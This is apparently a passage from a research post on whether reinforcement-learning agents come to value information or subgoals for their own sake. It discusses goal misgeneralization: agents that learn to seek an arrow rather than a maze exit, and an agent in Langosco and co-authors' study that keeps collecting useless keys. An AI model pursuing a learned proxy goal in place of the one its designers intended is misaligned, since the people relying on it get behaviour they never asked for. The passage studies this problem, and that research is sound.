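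A critic objected that the argument confused the agent's own exploration within a block with the training algorithm's exploration, which a mistaken goal in the agent doesn't normally control. The argument's proponent accepted the distinction but replied that it becomes less clear when an agent keeps training while in use.

The critic's second objection was that an agent uncertain about its goal would have an instrumental reason to investigate that goal. The proponent agreed that this could work in principle, but doubted that we know how to give an agent the right uncertainty or check that we had succeeded. The proponent later called the original post somewhat confusing and recommended a newer one.

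An RL² agent receives its reward as an input, so it can test whether the arrow or the exit gives the reward. If the arrow gives the reward in half of the training mazes and the exit gives it in the other half, training can reinforce trying both, which is ordinary exploration. If the arrow is always at the exit during training, the agent never benefits from telling them apart. The problem therefore comes more from the lack of training mazes that separate the two than from exploration being instrumental.

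Intrinsic curiosity wouldn't necessarily solve this problem either. A curious agent might visit both the arrow and the exit and discover that only the exit gives a reward. But if its goals were to reach arrows and to learn about mazes, this discovery would give it no reason to change its behaviour.

### Subgoals that outlast their usefulness

A devaluation test would give the most direct evidence that an agent had come to value information for itself. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and his co-authors came close to such a test, but with keys instead of information. They trained an agent in mazes where it earned reward only by opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce, so it made sense to collect every one. In new mazes with more keys than chests, the agent still collected keys it had no use for.

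This shows that a behaviour can continue after it stops being useful, but the agent may not have valued keys. A stored rule to pick up any key in sight would produce the same behaviour. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could change how the agent gets keys, as Zheng and colleagues did when they swapped the directions of movement, and see whether it finds a new way to collect them.

Other cases of excessive exploration are weaker evidence, because the agents were still receiving a reward for it. Singh and colleagues gave simulated animals various rewards for opening boxes that could contain food. With some of these rewards, the animals opened boxes more often than they did with the best reward function, but didn't take the time to eat what was inside. HyperX's agent stayed on top of its mountain while the training bonus was high there. Neither experiment shows what an agent would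 do after the reward for exploring had ended.

No published experiment appears to have used information itself as the outdated subgoal. The devaluation tests for the two-armed bandit would be a simple starting point.
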